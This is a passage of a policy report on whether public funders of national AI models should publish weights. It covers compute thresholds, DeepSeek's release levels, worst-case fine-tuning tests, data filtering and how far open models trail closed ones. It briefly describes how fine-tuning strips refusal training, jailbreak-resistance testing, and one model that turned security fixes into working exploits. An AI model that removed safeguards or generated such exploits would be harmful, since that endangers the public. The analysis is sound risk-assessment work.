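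None of these developers is known to have held back its model because it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-SW3's documentation comes closest to giving a safety reason, but the risks it describes are bias and unreliable output. TNO mentions only "security", which could mean many things, including the security of publishers' articles. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* gives attribution and non-commercial use as typical restrictions, and neither has to do with danger. Meta, by contrast, cited chemical and biological risk when it declined to open Muse Spark, a far stronger model.

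Most public developers have had nothing dangerous to publish, so their choices don't show that they are indifferent to danger. Nobody has yet tested these forms of release against the problem that worries safety researchers. A request to depart from open release is likely to be about copyright or money, and officials can often meet it without closing the model. Text with limited rights may require a second, non-commercial version of the model, as in Poland. A developer that needs income from large companies can reserve the right to sell hosted access and publish the weights for everyone else. Where contributors may withdraw their data, it makes sense to keep a register of users.

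If a funder wants to restrict a model because of its hazardous capabilities, a licence would not stop the people it is worried about, and gated access would help only if it admitted very few holders, each able to guard the weights as carefully as the developer. In practice that leaves hosted access or a closed model. TNO plans a hosted version of GPT-NL, so it could in principle withhold the weights of a later, more capable version and keep serving its customers. But they could no longer run the model on their own servers, which is a large part of what it offers them. TNO is itself testing the model on its own servers because it handles classified and privacy-sensitive documents and wanted to avoid sending them to another organisation's computers.

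## Testing whether a model is too dangerous to publish

Only hosted access and closure keep the weights from a determined misuser, and both take away much of what the public paid for. A funder therefore needs to determine before release which models are dangerous enough to justify these restrictions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with public weights, shows the risk of finding out later. According to *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, people discovered only after the model's release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The original eventually disappeared from its official page, but copies still circulate widely.

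### Why a test for a hosted service is not enough

A company that offers hosted access can test its whole service, including the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The underlying model may contain a lot of information about pathogens, but if the filters work, few users will reach it.

When DeepSeek publishes a model, the filters and other safeguards on its servers are not included (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The published model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can remove that training, so a test that counts refusals doesn't show how the model would behave after a misuser has fine-tuned it.

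A publisher needs to know what a skilled, hostile person could do with the model after modifying it. Testers should therefore run it without filters or refusals, give it web search and other tools, and try to make it as good at dangerous tasks as a well-funded outsider could.

Testers also need to leave a margin for later discoveries. If someone finds a way to draw more ability out of a hosted model, its operator can add a filter the next day, but everyone who holds a copy of a published model can use the discovery. A model that passes narrowly today could fail the same test in two years, even with the same weights.

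Any such test also needs a threshold. Regulators and developers have based theirs on the amount of computing used in training, how the model compares with others, or what it can do.

### The AI Act's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

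Below the threshold, developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above the threshold, they lose this exemption and must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though theft protection serves little purpose once anyone can download the weights.

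A developer can estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of text. Processing one token, a fragment of text, takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. During training, the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per weight for every token:

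training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Apertus 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 63 per cent of the threshold. A model with 400 billion weights, the minimum for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, would need 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on the same data, more than three times the threshold.

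The second calculation assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token through only a few blocks of weights, so the formula should count only the active weights. The downloadable file still contains all the weights.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
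|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIA-40B | 40 billion | 9.37 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights in total | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Hypothetical mixture of experts, 400 billion weights in total | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% |
| Hypothetical dense model, 400 billion weights | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 360% |

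These estimates are too low for models that had a lot of later training. The act counts all the computing used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training text. This can add a good deal to the total for a model trained extensively to reason.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a much stronger model than Apertus, yet by this estimate it took about half as many operations to train. A compute threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Its advantage is that a funder knows roughly how much computing a project will use before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. If the figure is high, the funder can set aside money and machine time for safety tests.

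The estimate also matters for EUROPA, the winner of the Frontier challenge, because its best argument for withholding a dangerous model depends on the act's duties for models with systemic risk. A dense EUROPA model with about 500 billion weights would cross the threshold after training on 3.3 trillion tokens. With the mixture-of-experts design that the competition favoured and only a tenth of its weights active, the model would need 33 trillion tokens and might never be presumed to pose systemic risk.

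Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A ministry that fine-tunes a foreign model for its own language will rarely come close to that threshold, however capable the original model is.

### DeepSeek's comparison with leading models

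DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the most widely used open-weight models, adopted a relative threshold. On 3 December 2026 it published "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy" (translated title, from IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*) in the transparency section of its website. DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.

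DeepSeek places each new model at one of three levels in each of these areas. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the company makes a separate comparison for each area because a model can trail the leaders in general rankings and still have a worrying ability in one specific task.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
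|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above those leading models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that confirms a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

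DeepSeek defines a red line as a level of risk it will not accept. It may not release an L3 model with open weights unless the risk that remains after safeguards is clearly below that line. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

Under the policy, approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website does not authorise the company to publish its weights. Every model that it proposes to publish must be tested in all four areas without the service's filters. The tests cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work. As 刘 explains, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. That distinction is useful for judging loss of control but less useful for misuse, because a person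 who holds the weights can train the model to behave differently.

The relative threshold is easier for a small developer to apply. The developer only has to decide whether its model gives more help with a biological weapon than other models do, not how much help is too much. DeepSeek can run the same tests on its own model and the strongest open-weight model and compare the scores.

However, the threshold moves whenever somebody else publishes a stronger model. A model at L2 in January could be at L1 by December, with the same abilities and fewer conditions, because a less careful company had released something better. This makes sense if an additional release adds little to a danger that already exists, but it also lets the least careful publisher set the standard for everyone else.

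Comparisons with closed models are harder, because outsiders usually have to test them with their filters on and cannot test unreleased models at all. This makes the leading models look weaker than they are, so a new model would reach L3 sooner, which errs on the side of caution. Testing one's own model half-heartedly would be more dangerous, since a low score puts it at a lower level with fewer conditions.

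The red lines are also vague. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an emerging international discussion. Outsiders cannot check the margin of safety because the company privately estimates and records the two quantities it compares. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts but does not have to. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

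Even so, the policy is a large change from DeepSeek's earlier position. In an undated explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek wrote that "we publicly release all model weights", with no exception for dangerous ones. When it released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the accompanying documentation. DeepSeek may have run some anyway. An unnamed source had told the South China Morning Post that the company evaluated "frontier risks" internally (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*), and the newspaper noted that Chinese companies do not announce the results of such evaluations. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for about 31 of them (3.6 per cent).

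If national developers adopted DeepSeek's levels, nearly all their models would probably be at L1 in every area, since better open-weight models exist. The rule would place almost no burden on them today. It would start to matter for a project like Korea's planned "frontier AI" model, which aims to come close to the best open models from China.

### Testing what a model can do

Many large developers base their limits on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that measures AI systems, describes capability thresholds as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Such a threshold doesn't move when a competitor publishes a stronger model, but someone has to measure whether a model has reached it.

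*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang et al., 2025) describes the most relevant test, which OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers imitated a capable attacker by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in an environment where it could run code.

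They then compared the altered model with others. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models available at the time, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The comparison with o3 checked gpt-oss indirectly against an absolute limit, because OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below that limit. The comparison with open models resembles DeepSeek's rule, under which gpt-oss might have been at L2 for biology. The study measured the right thing for someone about to publish weights, which is how bad the result could be, assuming that safeguards would fail.

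The result depends on the skill of the people playing the attacker. OpenAI has some of the world's best model trainers, so its failure to make gpt-oss outperform o3 is fairly reassuring. The same result from a university team with only two weeks would be much weaker evidence. OpenAI also wanted to publish the model it was testing, although it asked outside experts to review its methods. The tests measured how well the model completed tasks and answered questions, so they could not show how much it would help a person in a laboratory.

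*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The trial ran between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. Both attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

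| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the task with the largest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a small disadvantage, to 2.62.

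The trial shows that a model's high scores on written biology tests can greatly overstate how much it helps a beginner in the lab. It is weaker evidence that publication is safe, because so few people in either group completed the whole series that the trial could have missed a real effect. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist might use the same advice better. The models tested were from mid-2025.

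No funder could wait for a trial like this before each release, since the participants needed a summer and the results appeared half a year later. Testing in stages is cheaper. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, starts with inexpensive preliminary tests. Only developers whose models cross a set threshold for general ability move on to the more demanding measures for frontier models. This would suit most national projects, because a team whose model writes poor code and fails school-level science questions does not need to hire virologists to test it.

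A model that crosses the general threshold needs testing closer to OpenAI's study, which takes computing time and people. A laboratory that has spent its whole allocation on training will have neither. If the funder reserves part of the allocation for tests, the project can still run them when the model is ready.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. This protection stays in the weights, unlike a filter on a website. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents about dangerous biology removed. An automatic filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a separate model then checked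 them. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by later safety training. In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic reported a smaller effect from its own filtering. Its model lost about a third of its advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction, with no significant loss elsewhere.

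O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering limits what a model remembers but not its ability to read and reason, and a more capable model will do more with a document it finds online. The models tested were also about a tenth the size of the larger Apertus, so the results may not hold for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, which could infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

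Cyberattack skills are harder to filter out of training data. Much of the ability to break into computers comes from being good at programming, and a funder that wants a useful model will not remove programming. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, Alibaba and Tencent have instead released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. A worst-case study like OpenAI's could show how well these reductions survive fine-tuning by outsiders.

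A project has to decide before training whether to filter its data, so a funder that wants filtering must ask for it at the start. A project that starts from Llama or Qwen cannot filter out what the base model has already learnt, and filtering only the text it adds would change very little.

For a fully open model, a public record of everything the filter removed would amount to an index of the most dangerous documents in the collection. A funder can instead require the developer to publish the data it used and a general description of the filter, and to show the list of removed documents only to an outside reviewer. This makes the model slightly less reproducible.

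### What national developers have tested

No maker of a national model appears to have published a test of hazardous capability before releasing its weights, though several have published other safety results. The Apertus team measured bias, toxic language and how readily the model complied with harmful requests. K2 Think's developers reported how often it refused dangerous questions and how well it resisted prompts meant to bypass its safety rules. These tests are useful to a town hall that wants to put a chatbot on its website, but they provide little evidence of what someone could do with an altered copy.

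Two companies connected to national projects have written policies on dangerous models. METR lists one from South Korea's Naver and one from G42, which helped build K2 Think and has invested in Domyn. Such a policy only commits a company to run tests, and Naver was out of the Korean contest before the teams published their second-round models.

It is unclear whether a bad test result would have stopped the release of Apertus, LLM-jp or Falcon. As far as anyone knows, their builders were free to withhold the weights, but none had said in advance what result would make a model too dangerous to publish. A team that has worked for two years, promised an open model and invited the press will find it easy to explain away an ambiguous score.

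In the Large AI Grand Challenge, a company with a dangerous model could have published a paper instead of its weights. In the Korean contest, a poor safety score could only lose a team points, and the second-round weights were public before the ministry evaluated them. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests first. It could do so because no funder was waiting for the weights.

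EUROPA could still test its model either before or after release. The consortium would have to use part of its year of supercomputer time or its own money to run a worst-case test. If the test showed that the model was too dangerous to publish, withholding it would conflict with the consortium's release condition.

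## Estimating what one more open model adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what people can do with the models and tools they already have. If a test showed that EUROPA's model helps people break into computers, its funder would still need to know whether they could already download something just as helpful. Releasing the model would add almost no risk if a better one for this purpose were already on Hugging Face. It could add a lot if this were the first model with that ability that people could run without anyone monitoring them, even if it looked unimpressive beside ChatGPT.

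An estimate of what a new open model adds to misuse risk should compare it with search engines, textbooks, closed models and existing open models. The best existing open model matters most, because a misuser can already keep a private copy of it, as they could with the new one. Nobody can recall those copies, so later releases can only raise the baseline.

### Five steps

1. **Choose the capability.** "Dangerous" is too broad to measure. "Turns a published security fix into an attack on people who haven't updated yet" is narrow enough.
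2. **Find the best open model that already has it.** Only weights that people can download today count, because companies postpone and cancel releases.
3. **Date both models.** If an open model already matched the new one, the months between the two releases are the new model's lag. If none did, the new model leads, and publishing it brings the capability forward.
4. **Compare cost and ease of use.** A model that does the same job for a fiftieth of the price, or on a laptop, adds something even if it comes second.
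5. **Count what else the project publishes.** Training data, code and instructions can help people build the next model.

The security-fix example is a real case from *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. An October 2026 report on the list describes how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A national model that did the same a year later at the same price would add very little. If it did so for $20 on an ordinary computer, it would still not be the first, but it would make such attacks available to people who can't spend $1,000.

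Price differences of this size already exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of hacking tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 always solved. At advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, about 45 times less.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 points, since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at three months and 7 points. Its 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

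A gap in points can be converted to months by comparing the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That falls between two closed models from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.7, released on the 13th) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on the 18th), so Kimi K2.6 reached their level about five months later. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, its nearest equal would be GPT-5 from August 2025, more than eight months earlier, and at the top it would have beaten every closed model then on sale.

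A short lag can also go with a wide gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the same method to another index and finds that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The closed companies had just made a large jump, and the lag in months will reflect it only once an open model tries to match it.

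AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months between open and closed models in hacking. It gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some that need ten years of security experience. It also tested them on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. One network test was a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they contain no active defenders. In most of 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

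Other estimates are close to this. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on cyber in October 2026. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

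All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model for a test they have seen.

AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before anyone can download the same capability. A national model shortens that time only if it reaches a capability before corporate open-weight models do.

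### Where the national models stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, publishes an Intelligence Index that covers several national models. *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026) gives the August 2026 scores of the four teams then left in the Korean contest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best open models that month, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both scored 60.

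Converting those gaps into months requires knowing how fast the open models were improving. *GLM-5.2 is the leading open weights model on the Intelligence Index v4.1* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, at 44 points. A slight change to the index in August seems to have raised GLM-5.2 by 2 points, so DeepSeek's adjusted score would be about 46. Kimi K3, from late July, has 60, which is a gain of 14 points in three months, or a little under 5 a month.

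| Korean model, July 2026 | Score | Points behind Kimi K3 | Months behind at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 47 | 13 | 3 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 37 | 23 | 5 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| K-Exaone 2.0 (LG) | 31 | 29 | 6 |

The release dates support the first row. Motif 3 scored about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, and worse than GLM-5.2, released in June. The other three rows are minimums, because they assume that open models improved just as fast before April as after it. By late August Upstage had another model, Solar Pro 4, which scored 42. Money Today (2026) reported that it and Motif 3 had the highest scores of any models from outside the United States and China.

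Motif's result should worry anyone who assumes that public projects will always be far behind. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, estimate that computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million, including experiments, and say the company has fewer than 30 people. They call it the best open model from outside China. But Motif finished last with both the contest's expert reviewers and its users, so its benchmark score may overstate its ability. The Korean evaluation gave 25 of its 100 points to the Artificial Analysis index, which gave every team a good reason to tune its model for that index.

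Scores from different editions of the Artificial Analysis index cannot be compared. GLM-5.3 had 60 points in August and has 32 on the harder November edition, with no change to the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the November edition with 46, while K2 Horizon, from the Emirati institute behind K2 Think V2, has 18. The older K2 Think V2's lag is easier to estimate. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich mittelgroßer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (40B-150B)* gives it 11 points, against 12 for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released five months earlier. gpt-oss-120b was not the strongest open model of its time, since the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on Epoch's index. K2 Think V2 was therefore probably eight months or more behind the best corporate open weights.

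Apertus has no score from Artificial Analysis. *Apertus 8B Instruct Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* notes that no public API offers the model, and the same is true of the entry for the 70-billion-parameter version. The best substitute is the opinion of Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus. He estimated in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. Open models then trailed closed ones by three months, which would put Apertus about 21 months behind the best open models.

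Some user data is consistent with a long lag. The Zurich agency Liip scored the answers its chatbots gave to real users between January and June 2026. It rated 40.2 per cent of Apertus 1.0's answers as good, against 70.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The comparison is rough because the two models ran in different systems and answered different questions. Liip found version 1.5 more useful, but that does not establish how many months it cut from the lag.

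ALIA and Falcon do not appear to have scores on the same index either. Their funders could get comparable scores cheaply, because the weights are public. An evaluator can run the national model and one corporate open model from each of the last eight quarters on a fixed set of tests, and see which quarter's model the national model matches. Using fixed tests also avoids the problem of the index changing between editions. For a decision about hazardous capability, the tests should cover hacking or biology.

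### Downloads

How many people use a model is another rough guide to what it adds. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* summarises a study that counted first-year downloads of the most popular models on Hugging Face in 2025.

| Origin of the model | Downloads in 2025 (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,700 | 44.2% |
| United States | 1,700 | 27.9% |
| Individual users | 850.8 | 13.9% |
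| International or online groups | 439.0 | 7.2% |
| United Kingdom | 167.2 | 2.7% |
| Germany | 144.7 | 2.4% |
| Switzerland | 30.9 | 0.5% |
| France | 30.8 | 0.5% |
| Spain | 8.3 | 0.1% |

These shares count everything that developers in a country publish, including image and speech models from private companies, not just national models. Swissinfo reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. Even if all of those downloads had happened in 2025, they would make up only 13 per cent of the Swiss total. gpt-oss-120b gets four million downloads in about six weeks. Download figures describe a model's reach better than its danger, because one office can download a model many times and a criminal needs to download it only once.

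### What a trailing model still adds

A model two years behind the best open weights, such as Apertus, adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse. Someone who wants help with hacking has no reason to choose it, because the safeguards on stronger open models do little to prevent such use. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help to develop attacks, and The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so without refusing.

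But an index score leaves out much of what a project publishes, most clearly the training data and recipe. Developers disclosed the training data of only 39 per cent of popular models in 2025, down from nearly 80 per cent in 2022, according to The Decoder. On Artificial Analysis's separate openness index, Apertus 70B and K2 Think V2 share the top score of 89 out of 100 with three of Ai2's OLMo models. Singapore's SEA-LION team built one of its versions on Apertus because of this openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model and how its makers trained it.

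A recipe could in principle add risk as well. Motif plans to publish its training code, which could teach a company or government with $15 million, though not a lone attacker, how to train a model of the same quality. The fifth step therefore matters when the concern is well-funded groups, and a funder should check whether the recipe contains anything that the Chinese companies' technical papers don't already explain.

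**Language** matters too, because general rankings mostly test English. About 40 per cent of Apertus's training data is in other languages, and Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. The Korean models are cheaper to run in Korean because they split the same text into fewer tokens, and every token takes computing. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Upstage's model fits 4.41 bytes of Korean text into each token on the company's own office-work tests, against 3.54 for the best foreign model. At those rates, a 100,000-byte document would take about 22,700 tokens with Upstage's model and 28,200 with the foreign one.

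Upstage also claims that its earlier 100-billion-parameter model reached 110 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's performance in Korean, according to Asia Business Daily's *"National AI" Upstage Sola Open Surpasses China's DeepSeek in Performance*. The company ran that test itself, against a model more than six months old. Still, a model that trails in English can lead in a smaller language. This is mostly a benefit, but fluency is also what makes a model dangerous for fraud or propaganda. A funder worried about those uses should compare the model with the best open one in that language.

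Very small models may be missing from the rankings. According to CSCS, the Apertus team has published 16 compact versions, called Apertus Mini, for devices with little memory. These should be compared with the best open model that runs on the same device, and the competition is strong. In the November edition of the Artificial Analysis index, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 27 billion weights, scores 20, 2 points more than K2 Horizon, with 375 billion. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less before.

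Who uses a model also depends on trust. Some public offices won't use a Chinese model even on their own servers. They have some grounds for this, since many Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese falsehoods 60 per cent of the time in a NewsGuard study cited by The Decoder. For such an office, Apertus may be the only acceptable open model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of a June 2026 workshop, describes much of the demand for national AI as a search for cheap, multilingual models that are "good enough".

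Trust in a model's developer adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse, because criminals don't care who trained the model. It does add some risk of accidents, because a hospital may give a trusted model more responsibility than it can handle. A model that trails existing open models can bring considerable benefits while adding almost no risk of serious misuse. A funder can defend publishing it on those grounds without arguing that it is harmless.

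### If companies stop publishing

This defence depends on companies continuing to publish better models. Suppose they stop. Call the ability of the best corporate open weights at that moment *C*, and let them have been improving by *r* points a month. A public project that trails them by *L* months is at *C* − *rL*. If it keeps improving at the same pace, then after *t* months it has reached

*C* − *rL* + *rt*

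which equals *C* when *t* = *L*. The pace cancels out. After *L* months the public project is level with the best open model in the world, and everything better that it publishes after that is new to the public.

| Lag *L* | Project draws level, if companies stop at the end of 2026 | Distance behind closed models by then | Draws level if it runs at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Mid-2027 | 10 months | End of 2027 |
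| 12 months | End of 2027 | 16 months | End of 2028 |
| 24 months | End of 2028 | 28 months | End of 2030 |

The third column assumes that the closed companies start four months ahead of the open ones and continue at the old pace. The press will describe a model 28 months behind them as weak, and its funder may still consider it harmless. But its marginal risk would be much higher, because no one could download anything better.

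The jump may also come all at once. A project with a 12-month lag that publishes one model a year would catch up with the corporate open weights at the end of 2027. Its next release, at the end of 2028, would give the public a year of progress not available in any other open model. That progress would start from a high level, because the corporate open weights can already write attacks on browsers.

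The calculation assumes that every leading company stops. If only Moonshot stopped, the others would keep improving. In November 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the next open model by 13 points, so the public frontier might not advance for some months, but DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi or Mistral would probably overtake Kimi before a national project could. Some companies also have a strong interest in sustaining open models. Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia needs them, because otherwise a few large AI companies would buy most of its chips and could set the terms.

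Still, some developers appear to be retreating from open release. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach. Epoch's table lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although the company still publishes smaller models such as Qwen3.8 27B. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, and DeepSeek now has a policy under which it could withhold a model. Draft Chinese rules on exporting weights could take the decision away from companies. Moonshot published Kimi K3, but any company that earns over $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement to offer it.

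Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, which came out on 8 April 2026 and scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. The best open model that month, Kimi K2.6, scores 151.6. At Epoch's rate of 8 points every four months, releasing the weights would have advanced the best openly available model by about two months. It would also have given the public the chemical and biological abilities that had worried Meta, so the marginal risk was real.

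### What closure does to the national projects

But public projects might not keep the old pace, because many depend on the same companies. For 40 of the 50 language models in the CNAS count, the makers disclose how they built them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* divides these 40 into 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing open model, and 4 that combine the two approaches. The 23 projects that built on existing models name 36 base models between them, since some used more than one.

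| Base model family | Company | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral | 7 |
| Gemma | Google | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 5 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI | 3 |
| Other | | 1 |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Greece's Krikri are all built on Llama, as are TAIDE and Latam-GPT. The number of projects built on Qwen was growing. Only one used it before 2025, but one more did in each quarter of that year, including two in Thailand. Chavez estimated that, at that rate, Chinese weights could be the base for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027 if Alibaba kept publishing them.

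If Meta and Alibaba stopped releasing their best models, the 19 projects that only build on others' models would still have the old files. They could go on fine-tuning Llama 3.1 for years, and Meta may still publish weaker models. But the fine-tuned models' ability would stay close to that of the base model, because training an old model on an extra year of Indonesian text does not make it reason like a new one, so the reversal would never happen for these projects.

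It could happen for the 21 that train from scratch, but perhaps not on schedule. Several of the Korean teams reportedly learned from published Chinese designs, which they would no longer see. Computing power is also scarce, and Swissinfo notes that Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public supply. But governments might spend far more. Stanford FSI reports that when Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, other countries worried mainly about the American "kill switch", and the case for national models grew stronger. A state that has just lost its foreign supplier will also find it easier to match a level others have already reached than to surpass it.

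Projects that have lost their base model would need a new one, and some would look to the remaining public models. SEA-LION has already used Apertus, and Swissinfo counts more than a hundred other versions of it. A funder considering whether to withhold the next such model would then have to weigh both that its release would add more danger than any earlier one and that more countries would be waiting for it.

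## Finding out who can stop a release

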